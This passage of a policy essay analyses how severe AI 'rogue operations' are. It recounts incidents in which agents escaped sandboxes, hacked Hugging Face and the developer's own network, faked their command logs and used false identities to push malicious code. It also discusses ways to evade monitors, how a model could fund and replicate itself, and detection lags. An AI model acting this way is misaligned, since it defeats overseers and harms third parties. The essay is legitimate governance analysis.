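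The new board of July 8 is not good evidence of persistence either, because Wijk and colleagues found that the agent that founded it was unaware of an earlier one. OpenAI notes that the research model had been in training while agents were using the original board, and that unauthorized communication became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model. The model seems to have learned a habit of unauthorized communication, which then produced a new operation after OpenAI had ended the old one.

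The intrusion into OpenAI's own network raises a different problem, because access persisted without an AI system persisting. On July 13 agents stole a key that let them create administrator credentials for the package store. On July 19 agents running on a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to make themselves administrators again. As OpenAI points out, no program had to keep running in the meantime. Like a dormant copy of a model's weights, a working key left in a shared folder is dangerous, and responders have to find it before they can call an incident closed.

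OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC that day, about five and a half hours after the 12:03 alert. Agents had gained full control of one of the underlying machines at 15:59. By July 23 staff reported shutting down everything running on the research model's family, but on July 29 they found one more version, with little traffic. OpenAI does not suggest that this version had kept itself going. Even so, a company that needs six more days to find all the running copies of its own model would have trouble proving that a rogue operation was over.

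The case fits some related definitions better. It was arguably a rogue deployment in Redwood Research's sense once agents were working outside the sandbox, which was the main safety measure still in force. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" showing that loss-of-control incidents are now possible, without calling it one.

### The AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident in the same month. It was comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models attack them in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 occasions, in 10 of those runs, when an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

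In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created false identities to pressure one of them into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. Red Sky Alliance's *Mythos 5* reports that the effort lasted 34 hours. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

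AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not escape. It also had not told them to leave outsiders alone. Whether their actions were unsanctioned therefore depends on the default for actions the instructions didn't cover. OpenAI's *Model Spec* requires explicit permission for hacking by default, and an assignment to attack a simulated network hardly permits deceiving a stranger. AISI's setup was partly to blame, because faulty prompts in some runs led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond its task. In other runs, the agent behaved this way even though it had the information it needed to solve the task properly.

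The agents chose their own targets and methods, but AISI had started the runs and could end them. It ended them within an hour of the alert on July 28, three days after the first of the actions. The test had no monitoring of its own. The alert came from general network monitoring, which picked up traffic through Tor, a service that hides where internet traffic comes from.

This case resembles the message board in that an agent left notes for other agents on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The notes invited them to collaborate and explained how to reuse the agent's accounts. Later agents found the notes and followed them. The material stayed online after the runs ended, and AISI had to work with GitHub to remove it.

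### Tests connected to the wrong network

Ferguson's description fits another group of incidents much better. Anthropic reported four in which Claude models were taking cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A similar error at Irregular, a firm that tests models for OpenAI, let models reach the internet from tests the firm had meant to isolate.

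If a model attacks a real computer because its instructions describe that computer as part of an exercise, the attack is unsanctioned, because nobody with authority meant to allow it. But a person assigned the hacking, and someone mistakenly gave the model a real target, so the attack is an accident in a sanctioned job, much like an agent running past its end date because of a bug. The verdict would change if the model worked out that the target was real and continued anyway. It would then have knowingly exceeded its limits, though it still would not have kept itself running.

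The same questions apply to three other cases. An OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal, Gemini models carried out intrusions during an outside laboratory's test, and agents edited a public wiki for months. Entering a portal is a single act, so however serious it was, it would count as rogue operation only if it were part of a lasting operation. The Gemini intrusions took place within a test that people had set up, so they are closer to the AISI case than to a system running on its own. The wiki edits went on longest, but they could have come from one agent that kept renewing itself or from hundreds of short jobs that people had started. Only the self-renewing agent would be persistent in the sense the definition requires.

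### What outsiders can establish

The table classifies the events for which the records are detailed enough.

| Event | Unsanctioned? | Autonomous? | Persistent? | Who detected it, and after how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message board and takeover of OpenAI's package store, May 12 to July 5 | Yes | Partly: agents chose it, OpenAI supplied the runs | No: the shared project outlasted single runs, but only because OpenAI started new ones | OpenAI staff, after about two weeks; its response leaders, after nearly ten |
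| Attack on Hugging Face, July 11 to 13 | Yes | Partly, for the same reason | No, for the same reason | Hugging Face, within two and a half days; OpenAI, after nine days |
| Intrusion into OpenAI's network, July 13 to 19 | Yes | Partly, for the same reason | No: access lasted, but no system kept itself running | OpenAI, after six days |
| AISI's test, July 25 to 28 | Yes, by default | Partly: agents chose the targets, AISI supplied the runs | No | AISI, after three days |

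None of these events meets all three elements of the definition. Each began as an authorized run and then exceeded its limits, and each depended on computing power that people were providing for another reason. For the attack on Hugging Face to count as a catastrophe, the definition would have to drop the persistence requirement or place the endpoint at the start of an operation.

Autonomy is the hardest element to establish from outside. Hugging Face knew at once that the intruder had no permission to be on its servers, and it could measure how long the intrusion lasted. It also correctly described the attack as the work of "an autonomous AI agent system". But in a security report "autonomous" means that no person was typing the commands, which would also be true if criminals had directed an agent to attack the company. Hugging Face supposed that the attacker was using either a public model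 with its safeguards defeated or one without restrictions. Establishing that nobody had ordered the attack required OpenAI's records of what it had asked the agents to do, because nothing on Hugging Face's servers could have shown it.

Even those records need careful handling. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In at least 7% of the transcripts, an agent had faked parts of the record of its own commands. The examples found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on the questions, but OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published account. A regulator deciding whether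 an operation was autonomous would need at least as much access, without the developer choosing the dates or what to leave out.

The cases also expose a gap in the definition, which refers to "an AI system" but doesn't specify where one system ends and the next begins. In both July incidents, agents picked up work that others had left for them. Such agents can reasonably be treated as one system when they share tools and knowingly continue one another's work. The next question is who starts the new agents, and in July OpenAI and AISI did. If agents had used the access they gained to launch their own successors, and those successors had outlasted the shutdown, the operation would have met all three elements.

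## Arguments for and against placing the endpoint before damage

Placing the harm endpoint at rogue operation rather than at damage needs a justification, because a rogue operation could run for months without doing any harm. Harm can also occur without a rogue operation, as it did when agents attacked Hugging Face. Supporters of the earlier endpoint have four main arguments.

### Many disasters would start this way

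Shlegeris makes the first argument in his post for Redwood Research. It has four steps:

1. Causing a catastrophe is hard. An AI would need either a few actions far beyond human ability or a very large number of more ordinary ones.
2. The first models powerful enough to be dangerous will probably not be wildly more capable than people, so they will need the large number.
3. While the developer's safety measures apply, every action is another chance to catch the AI.
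4. Launching a rogue deployment takes few actions, and afterward the AI can take the rest with far fewer constraints.

An AI trying to cause a catastrophe would probably start a rogue deployment first, because taking many suspicious actions while monitored would likely get it caught. If a monitor has a 1% chance of catching each suspicious action, an AI that needs five such actions avoids detection about 95% of the time, while one that needs a thousand avoids it about once in 23,000 attempts. This part of the argument weakens as models improve, since a more capable AI may need fewer actions.

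The calculation also assumes that each check is independent of the others, and Shlegeris describes ways this could fail. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to ignore its rules, might make a monitoring model approve everything, and then an AI taking a thousand actions would be no more likely to be caught than one taking a single action. An AI might reason in a code that neither people nor monitors notice. It might slip small errors into intelligence analyses until a government starts a foolish war, or sabotage research meant to show whether other models are safe. An AI could do all of this inside authorized work, without a lasting rogue operation. The Hugging Face attack, though much less subtle, did not need one either.

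The usual reply is that the argument covers many disasters but not all. Shlegeris accepts this and proposes that developers split their safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) into two parts. In the first, they would show that the AI won't directly cause a catastrophe while the safety measures are in place, and in the second, that no rogue deployment will start during that time. An endpoint at rogue operation covers only the second part, so an assessor who used it alone would not check whether the AI could directly cause a catastrophe.

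Another problem is that the argument shows only what share of disasters begin with rogue operations, and that share can be high even if few rogue operations end in disaster. In the earlier invented example, one in a hundred lasting rogue operations does great damage, which gives a yearly risk of 0.02%. If sabotage and other routes add another 0.01%, two-thirds of disasters begin with a rogue operation, even though 99% of lasting rogue operations don't lead to one. Those figures would justify guarding closely against rogue operations, which is the purpose of a red line, but not treating each one as if the disaster had already happened.

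### Prevention gets much harder afterward

Monitoring, spending limits and stop buttons work only on the copies of a model that they cover. Once a copy runs outside them, people must rely on slower tools, such as police investigations, requests to cloud companies or, at worst, disconnecting networks. If the start of a rogue operation is the last point at which prevention is easy and reliable, that seems a sensible place to assign severity.

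Several groups worry that autonomous AI systems could become hard to stop. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) summarizes a closed discussion among 76 experts from 16 countries. Some of them feared that the window for intervening "could quickly vanish" once a system could deceive people, hide its goals or secure its own persistence. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a self-sustaining population of agents that outlives its original task. Because such agents would pass work to one another across many organizations, no single party would have the authority to shut all of them down. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) found that models can break into other machines and copy themselves there, and says that copies that spread would have "no single off switch".

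The objection is that some rogue operations can still be stopped. A company can shut down its own data center, though at great expense, and METR judged that rogue deployments in early 2026 could not have survived a high-priority effort to stop them. Unapproved copies running under full monitoring also count as rogue operations, even though it is not too late to stop them.

Supporters can answer that an off switch helps only if somebody knows to use it and is willing to. Shutting down a data center interrupts everyone who relies on it, so managers will hesitate when the evidence is ambiguous. OpenAI's on-call staff, for example, let the tests continue after the June alert about the message board. An AI running an internal operation could also use the delay to prepare an external one.

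This argument is convincing for copies spread across machines with many owners, but weak for one job in one data center. An assessor who applied it consistently would judge severity by how hard it is to regain control, as in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and would no longer consider whether the operation was permitted. Supporters of the rogue-operation endpoint therefore need a separate reason to use permission as the test. They can argue on practical grounds that nobody knows, when an operation starts, how hard it will be to stop.

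### People can recognize it without a forecast

An investigator can establish a rogue operation from records of what has already happened. Scoring damage requires either a prediction or a wait.

Waiting for proof of damage can leave harms unaddressed. In the Future Society's discussion, several participants raised this concern about AI systems that manipulate people. Psychological harm often appears late and varies from person to person, so they argued that demanding "quantifiable evidence" before acting could mean that nobody ever addresses the systemic harms. Something similar could happen with a rogue operation that gathers resources for a year before using them.

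Critics doubt that the event is so easy to recognize. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, say that "loss of control" and "deception" are hard to define and prove. They thought the public evidence in July could support saying either that the Hugging Face agents deceived their developer or that they simply used every available means to finish a task. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that people's ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do. Uuk and colleagues add that in the most severe cases investigators may be unable to detect an incident or attribute it to a particular system.

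The definition of rogue operation avoids part of this difficulty because it does not depend on intentions. But an investigator still has to find the operation and show that no person was directing it, usually from the developer's records. The developer is therefore best placed to observe a rogue operation, but it also has the most to lose by announcing one.

Damage is also hard to measure. A company may need months to work out what a cyberattack cost, and longer to show that an AI carried it out. The tests for damage and for rogue operation are both imperfect, but the test for rogue operation can produce a result earlier. That is useful for reporting, because the developer has to file the report and already holds the records. An international red line, however, would need inspectors with access to those records. Recognizing a rogue operation early also doesn't show how serious it is, since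 people can recognize many trivial events early too.

### Reports of mass harm come too late to inform anyone

The fourth argument comes from Arnold and Llerena, who wrote about the Hugging Face attack in the month it happened. Governments require companies to report incidents to learn things they would not otherwise know. AI companies know far more than governments about their own models, particularly unreleased models they use internally. When an event kills dozens of people or costs a billion dollars, the government and the public will hear about it anyway, so a law that requires reports only after harm on that scale yields little new information. Most of the reporting categories in American state laws require actual harm, though the threshold can be as low as a bodily injury. Arnold and Llerena want companies to report at least model theft and loss of control even when nobody has suffered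 harm.

They also list what a useful report would contain. For the Hugging Face attack, they wanted to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, and whether any of the harm was continuing. They think legislators are wrong to require proof of deception or increased catastrophic risk before a company must report, because officials need the report to find out whether either is present.

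One objection is that a company running millions of agent tasks could produce thousands of reports about trivial overreach, and officials might miss the important ones. Arnold and Llerena would keep most reports short, let companies combine and anonymize them, and relax deadlines except in the most severe cases. They would also let regulators change the list of reportable events, since some kinds of event become less informative once people understand them.

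Arnold and Llerena think loss of control should be sufficient but not necessary to require a report. Their main test is whether the information is likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. By that test, the first rogue operation would be extremely informative, but the hundredth of the same kind would be hardly informative at all. Repetition does not make a catastrophe less severe, so this argument supports the reporting version of the proposal but not the catastrophe version.

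### Who has proposed what

The best-known red line on AI systems copying themselves comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a meeting in Beijing, says that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval ...". The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*.

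The Beijing statement's rule on copying has no harm condition, so an AI system can break it before any damage occurs. Its rule on cyberattacks applies only to attacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".

The copying rule does not exactly match rogue operation. It covers any system that is able to copy itself, even one that never does. Read literally, it may already apply to the models that have copied themselves in experiments. It also covers a copy that sits idle, which is not a rogue operation, but it does not cover a system that stays on one machine and keeps itself running without permission.

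Later proposals built on the Beijing statement. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* proposes requiring developers to show national authorities that their systems will not cross such red lines. IDAIS scientists called for red lines again in the 2025 "Shanghai Consensus", which the newsletter *Special Edition* covered in its report on that year's World AI Conference.

In September 2025 more than 300 prominent figures backed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. One possible prohibition its organizers list is a ban on systems that can replicate themselves without explicit human authorization. Another, the "termination principle", would ban any system that could not be shut down immediately if people lost meaningful control of it, including systems that cannot copy themselves. But the campaign does not endorse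 any specific red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

Governments have so far committed to less. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on September 21, carries the names of 22 leaders, including those of Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore. The leaders agreed that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, and asked for shared reporting of serious safety incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could convene states when models cross capability thresholds. They did not propose a ban on self-copying. Three days later, *Statement on RSI 2026* (CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, 2026) welcomed the leaders' call and went further. Its main demand was a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and none of its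 listed demands concerned self-copying.

The table places each proposal on the scale of three strengths.

| Proposal | What it covers | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris, for Redwood Research | Any rogue deployment that starts while safety measures are in place | Red line, within a developer's own safety case |
| IDAIS | The ability to copy or improve itself without human approval | Red line |
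| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | The ability to replicate without authorization, and systems that people cannot shut down | Red line, offered as an example |
| Participants in The Future Society's discussion | Attempts to self-replicate or avoid shutdown | Red line, without full consensus |
| Arnold and Llerena | Loss of control, model theft and other revealing events, even if harmless | Reporting |
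| Leaders' call, from the President of the Republic of Finland | Serious safety incidents, which the leaders do not define | Reporting |
| CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect | Serious incidents, plus the means to shut systems down | Reporting |

None of these proposals treats a harmless rogue operation as a catastrophe in itself. The IDAIS scientists and The Future Society both argue for red lines because of what crossing them could lead to. The scientists want to avert a catastrophe, and The Future Society cites large-scale, irreversible harms to society.

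A supporter of the catastrophe version could instead argue that permanently losing control is bad even if nobody dies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* comes close to this when it describes situations from which people can never recover, which might range from dystopias to the complete marginalization of humanity. But that reasoning applies to losses of control that are permanent and very large, so it doesn't cover a copy running on one rented server for six months.

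### The rival view: severity should follow consequences

According to *Signals in the Noise*, early writers on AI safety treated loss of control mainly as a threshold: a system was either under human control or not. More recent work treats it as a matter of degree. The proposal to count rogue operation as a catastrophe also uses a threshold, but a lower one. People who treat loss of control as a matter of degree usually measure it by its consequences.

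Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research have worked out such a scale in some detail. They reviewed 130 works on the future of AI, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 whose outcomes were concrete enough to estimate an economic cost. The 12 included infrastructure failures, engineered pandemics, a war and four versions of human extinction.

They placed each scenario on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the "harm trajectory", which means stopping the AI from doing further harm and halting the harmful process it has already set off. They used economic impact as a proxy for both, reasoning that worse events cost more and that events such as blackouts and recessions cost more the longer they take to stop.

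The scale runs from 0, for a cost of $1, to 100, for a cost of $550 trillion, and it is logarithmic:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

So each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points. The scale has three bands:

- **Deviation** covers events that cost less than about $1.4 billion, or 62 points. Stix and colleagues took this boundary from a 2011 US government assessment that treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and they adjusted the figure for inflation.
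- **Bounded loss of control** covers events above that line that people can eventually contain, though perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
- **Strict loss of control** covers permanent events of the greatest severity, such as human extinction. The other four fall here.

This scale is attractive because officials can compare an AI incident with a hurricane or a pandemic and divide their attention accordingly. It also keeps the term "loss of control" from being overused, which was one of the researchers' aims. But the boundary could have been set elsewhere. The same US assessment set a threshold of only $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, so the US government would count a $500 million cyberattack on a power grid as a national-level event, while Apollo would count it as a deviation.

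A harmless rogue operation falls at the bottom of the scale. If it costs nobody anything, it scores zero or has no score. If the only cost is a $5 million investigation, it scores about 45, which is still a deviation. Stix and colleagues use the same dollar figure for both axes, so the operation gets the same low score for persistence. An operation that did no damage but defeated every attempt to stop it for ten years would appear in the same corner as a bug that an engineer fixed within an hour.

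The researchers recognize that their proxy is imperfect. They consider the two axes roughly equivalent for the 12 scenarios they plotted, but not for every possible event, and they suggest that later work could measure severity by health or wellbeing. Neither measure would raise the score of an operation that hurts nobody. A separate persistence score, based on how hard the system itself is to stop, would better account for such an operation.

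The evidence Stix and colleagues give for the lower boundary is also weaker than it looks. They found no concrete scenario below $1.4 billion and inferred that researchers do not use "loss of control" for smaller events. But their sample included only scenarios whose outcomes they could price, so it would have excluded any that ended with an AI running freely and harmlessly.

They accept that small events can provide information about large ones. Some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine", and loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which society is on the way to disaster before any damage appears. The score doesn't account for either possibility.

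*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses another scale based on consequences. Its top grade, "catastrophic", begins at more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. The scale's ten categories of harm extend beyond physical and financial harm to include damage to privacy and democratic norms, but they don't include losing control of an AI system.

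Supporters of the earlier endpoint can object that consequences are known only afterward. On its third day, a rogue operation that will prove harmless may look exactly like one that will end in disaster. An assessor who scores by consequences must either wait or use expected damage, which is the chance of a disaster multiplied by its cost. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, a 1% chance gives an expected damage of $1 billion, which is a deviation on Apollo's scale, while a 2% chance gives $2 billion, which is too large to count as one. Nobody can currently tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance, so a fixed rule has some appeal.

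By the same arithmetic, expected damage reaches $100 billion, the survey's threshold for a financial catastrophe, if a $100 billion disaster is certain or a $10 trillion disaster has a 1% chance of happening. People who expect the worst outcomes to be as bad as human extinction can therefore call a rogue operation catastrophic even when those outcomes are quite unlikely, while people who picture an expensive cyberattack cannot. Much of the disagreement about endpoints is about how bad the worst case would be and whether a rogue system could ever cause it.

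### Whether a rogue system could obtain enough money and computing power

An escaped model has to pay for its computers, and a large model needs many of them. Suppose its weights take up five terabytes and each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. Just holding the weights takes 63 chips, or in practice eight machines with eight chips each. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the machines would cost about $92,000 a month. One such installation could run many conversations at once, so it would do the work of a whole team.

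*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes how an agent might pay such bills. In an economic loop, it earns money and spends it on computing power. In a replication loop, it uses the surplus to start more copies, so that the lineage can survive the loss of any one copy. The main obstacle is that an agent has trouble using a bank because it has no legal identity. *Self-Sovereign Agent* points out that some providers of computing power and AI models accept cryptocurrency, and that companies are building payment systems for machines. An agent that rents access to someone else's model avoids the cost of hosting its own weights, but the provider can then cut it off.

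Those who think rogue systems would be hard to shut down emphasize how many suitable chips exist and how little some sellers ask about their customers. Participants in the Future Society's discussion considered denying advanced models access to large financial and cloud services, but recognized that a capable model might get around the ban by persuading people to acquire resources for it. If the operation were split into many small groups with little connection to one another, finding one would not lead police to the rest.

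Skeptics reply that an unsanctioned AI system becomes harder to hide as it grows. Using more chips lets it do more work but also creates more payments and network traffic for investigators to follow. It would also compete with legitimate companies that have far more hardware and can sell similar AI labor openly. This would limit its legal earnings and might push it toward crime, which attracts police. Its position would probably get worse as governments and chipmakers tracked chips more carefully.

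The outcome depends heavily on whether the operation can earn slightly more than it spends. If it loses money each month, it shuts down when its savings run out. If it earns 20% more than its costs each month and spends the surplus on expansion, it grows from one installation to about 80 in two years, or roughly 5,100 chips. That would be a serious criminal enterprise, but the largest AI companies use hundreds of thousands of chips.

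Direct evidence is limited because researchers have mostly tested the other steps. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, treats acquiring computing power and the money to buy it as central to the more dangerous forms of persistence, but leaves both out because they are complicated to simulate.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because "enough to matter" can mean several things. A rogue system could plausibly survive for a long time on a small scale even if governments tried to remove it. It is much less plausible that it could gather a significant share of the world's computing power while people were trying to stop it. A system that stayed small could still meet the definition of rogue operation, and so count as a catastrophe under that rule, while doing limited damage. If the skeptics are right about scale, the case for treating rogue operation as a catastrophe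 is considerably weaker. The case for reporting it hardly changes, because governments would want to know about even a small operation they could not remove.

### Three cases under both rules

Three invented cases show how the rules differ in practice.

In the first case, a model copies itself to rented servers and runs there for a month, paying its bills with honest programming work and harming nobody. In the second, an agent breaks out of a test and runs on a payment company's machines for three hours, until its computing budget runs out. It corrupts records and causes $2 billion of damage. In the third, an agent authorized to prepare training data for the company's next model stays within that job, but secretly alters the data so that the new model will hide its mistakes from its overseers.

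| Case | Rogue operation counts as catastrophe | Apollo's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless month-long escape | Catastrophe | Deviation, near 0 |
| Three-hour escape, $2 billion of damage | Not a rogue operation, because it did not persist | Bounded loss of control, about 63 on both axes |
| Sabotage without escape | Not a rogue operation, because the job was authorized | No score until damage appears |

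The rule based on rogue operation ranks the month of programming above the $2 billion attack. Few people who lost money in the attack would accept that ranking. Moving the endpoint to the start of an operation would count the attack, but it would also count every unauthorized copy that stops running within minutes. An assessor who uses this rule needs a separate entry for damage.

Apollo's scale ranks those two cases correctly by harm. But it gives the three-hour attack a persistence score of 63, although the agent stopped on its own, and gives the month-long escape almost none. A safety team that relied only on the scores would have little reason to find out how the escaped model got out, funded itself and kept running, even though a less honest model could do the same.

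Neither rule counts the sabotage when it happens. If the altered model later contributes to a $1 trillion disaster, Apollo's scale will give that disaster about 81 points, provided someone can trace it back to the data. The rule based on rogue operation will count the case only if the new model starts a rogue operation of its own. By then the company may have trained several more models on the same data.

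## Whether undetected cases are worse than detected ones

The secret change to the training data is dangerous mainly because nobody knows about it. If an engineer noticed it the next morning, the company would restore a clean copy and lose a day's work. A rogue operation also seems worse when nobody knows about it, so a severity scale could score undetected operations higher. Someone who already counts every rogue operation as a catastrophe would use the higher score only to rank catastrophes, but someone trying to separate grave operations from minor ones might use it to decide which get attention.

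### Four cases

People may discover a rogue operation quickly and stop it. They may discover it quickly but be unable to stop it, perhaps because it has copies in several countries and some of the machines' owners won't cooperate. They may discover it only after it has run for months, or they may never discover it and it will run until it breaks down or can't pay its bills.

The cases differ in how long people take to notice the operation (the detection lag) and then to stop it (the containment lag). The containment lag starts only when people notice the operation, so it never starts if nobody does. People may find an operation quickly but be unable to stop it, or find it late and stop it within the hour.

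In practice, it can be hard to say exactly when either interval ends. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* places a verification step between detection and containment. An alert might come from a rogue copy or from a colleague's forgotten test, so the time spent checking which it is belongs to the detection lag. Neutralization, which means permanently removing the threat, follows containment. A contained system may still exist, so if it starts running again when people lift the restrictions, the containment lag resumes.

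### How much the extra time matters

An undetected operation has more time to do damage. Its future victims also don't know to change their passwords, and cloud companies don't close its accounts. Nobody learns about the flaw that let it start, so another operation could start the same way.

Human hacking cases give some idea of how long an intruder can go unnoticed. In the intrusions that Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated in 2025, the median intruder had been inside for 14 days before the victim found out (*M-Trends 2026 Report*, 2026). For espionage groups and for North Korean IT workers, the median was 122 days. When an intrusion is detected late, much of what could be learned from it can be lost too. Intrusions that used a stealthy program called BRICKSTORM went unnoticed for 393 days on average. Companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days, so by then the victims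 could no longer tell how the intruder had got in.

Many lessons could be lost when cases go undetected, because harmless events are usually the most common. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents hurt nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If rogue operations follow a similar pattern, most of the available lessons will come from harmless ones, which are also the easiest to miss.

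A small calculation shows how much the extra time is worth. Suppose a rogue operation has the same chance, h, of doing serious damage on each day that it runs. The chance of one harmless day is 1 − h, and the chance of T harmless days in a row is (1 − h) multiplied by itself T times. When h is small, that is very close to exp(−hT), where exp is the exponential function. So:

chance of serious damage within T days = 1 − exp(−hT)

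If h is 0.5%, the chance is about 1% after two days, 26% after sixty, and 50% after about 139. The table shows this calculation for invented examples of the four cases, with two versions of the fourth.

| Case | Discovered | Stopped or ended | Chance of serious damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected and stopped | Day 2 | Day 2 | 1% |
| Detected but not stoppable for weeks | Day 2 | Day 60 | 26% |
| Detected late | Day 60 | Day 60 | 26% |
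| Never detected, runs out of money | Never | Day 10 | 5% |
| Never detected, runs for a year | Never | Day 365 | 84% |

An operation that people discover on day 2 and stop on day 60 is exactly as dangerous as one that they discover and stop on day 60, because the danger depends on T, the detection lag plus the containment lag. Shortening either lag by a day helps equally. A company that gets an alert within hours but takes two months to shut the operation down has gained very little from the alert. An undetected operation that fails after ten days is much less dangerous than a detected one that people spend two months trying to stop, so a scale that ranked every undetected case as worse than every detected one would rank these two in the wrong order.

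The 84% for the year-long case is a forecast made at the start. People tend to notice serious damage, and investigators might then trace it to the operation, which would make the case a late detection. The operations that nobody ever discovers will therefore tend to be those that did no visible damage. The main exceptions are cases where people blame the damage on something else, and cases like the altered training data, where the damage is hard to see.

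A company can even stop an operation without detecting it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* proposes automatic "circuit breakers" for accidental losses of control, similar to the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast. One reason to act automatically is that some incidents could move faster than people can make decisions. A timer that ends every job after a day unless a person renews it would also end many unnoticed rogue operations. This would make the company safer, though it might never learn that it had a problem.

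### When the danger changes over time

The assumption that the daily chance of damage is constant is probably wrong. A system might spend its first month earning money and making copies of itself, and do nothing harmful until it was ready. Suppose the daily chance of serious damage is zero for 30 days and 2% after that. Stopping the operation at any time in the first month prevents all the damage, but by day 60 there is a 45% chance that the damage has already happened. Early detection is then worth far more than the constant-chance formula implies. But responders who find the system in its first month may not hurry, because it will look harmless.

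Among human intruders, spies stay quiet for months, while some criminals break in only to pass their access to a second group. Mandiant found that the median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Discovering an intruder that fast on day 2 may be too late. Nobody has comparable records for rogue AI systems. *Signals in the Noise*, published in June 2026, reported that its detection methods could not be tested on real cases of loss of control because nobody had confirmed any.

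Discovery can itself change the danger. Let D be the detection lag, C the containment lag, h₁ the daily chance of damage before discovery, and h₂ the daily chance afterward:

chance of serious damage = 1 − exp(−(h₁D + h₂C))

Suppose the system learns that people have found it and decides to act while it still can, so that the daily chance of serious damage jumps from 0.5% to 5%. If people find it on day 2 and need until day 60 to stop it, the chance of serious damage is about 95%. If they don't find it until day 60 and stop it that day, the chance is only 26%. Early discovery is better in this example only if the responders can stop the system within about six days of finding it. They would have good reason to hide what they know until they can shut down all the copies at once, although this would delay warning possible victims.

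The response can also reduce the danger while the operation is still running. If warnings, new passwords and closed accounts halve the daily chance of damage to 0.25%, discovery on day 2 lowers the chance of damage by day 60 to 14%, compared with 26% if nobody had known. So detection can help even when containment fails. How much it helps depends on what the system and the people do next, which a fixed penalty for being undetected would not capture.

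### Looking harder makes the record look worse

Severity scores also go into records of past incidents, which regulators and the public may use to compare companies. Suppose two developers each have ten rogue operations in a year. One monitors its systems closely and finds eight, while the other hardly looks and finds two. The careful developer then appears more dangerous in the record. Scoring undetected cases as more severe can't correct this, because the eight operations the second developer missed aren't in the record.

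Nobody can score an operation until someone detects it, and one found years later enters the record as a late detection. The grade for undetected cases would therefore always be empty, and in practice the extra severity would fall on late discoveries. A developer that searched its old logs and found an operation from the previous year would get one of the worst scores available, which it could have avoided by deleting the logs.

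Hospitals have already run into this problem with a common quality measure, the rate of blood clots recorded after surgery, which made hospitals look worse if they scanned for clots more often. Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013) studied the measure in *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*, using Medicare claims for nearly 955,000 discharges from 2,786 US hospitals. Per 1,000 patients, the quarter of hospitals that scanned least did 32 scans and recorded 5.0 clots, while the quarter that scanned most did 167 scans and recorded 13.5. The researchers had adjusted the clot rates for patients' risk, so the difference is less likely to come from some hospitals having patients with more clots. They also found that hospitals with more accreditations and other signs of quality did more to prevent clots, yet recorded more of them.

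Monitoring may also reduce the true number of bad events, but slowly. *Beyond the operating room*, a review of research on infections after bowel surgery, cites a study in which hospitals with better audits recorded more infections. Two other studies in the review linked each extra year of surveillance to slightly fewer infections, and the benefit was clearest after the fifth year. A third found no link. If AI companies are similar, a regulator that compared them during the first few years of monitoring could easily rank the safer ones as worse.

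At least one published scale for AI is open to this problem. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose warning levels for loss of control, in which Level 0 means normal operation with "no observed indicators". A company that had never looked for any indicators would be at Level 0, the same level as a company whose systems are under control.

### Why a company might prefer not to know

Even an honest company may investigate itself less than it should, because what it finds can lead to fines. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes how the Coors brewery reviewed its own emissions in Colorado and discovered that spilled beer was releasing illegal amounts of ethanol vapor. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have known about without the company's review.

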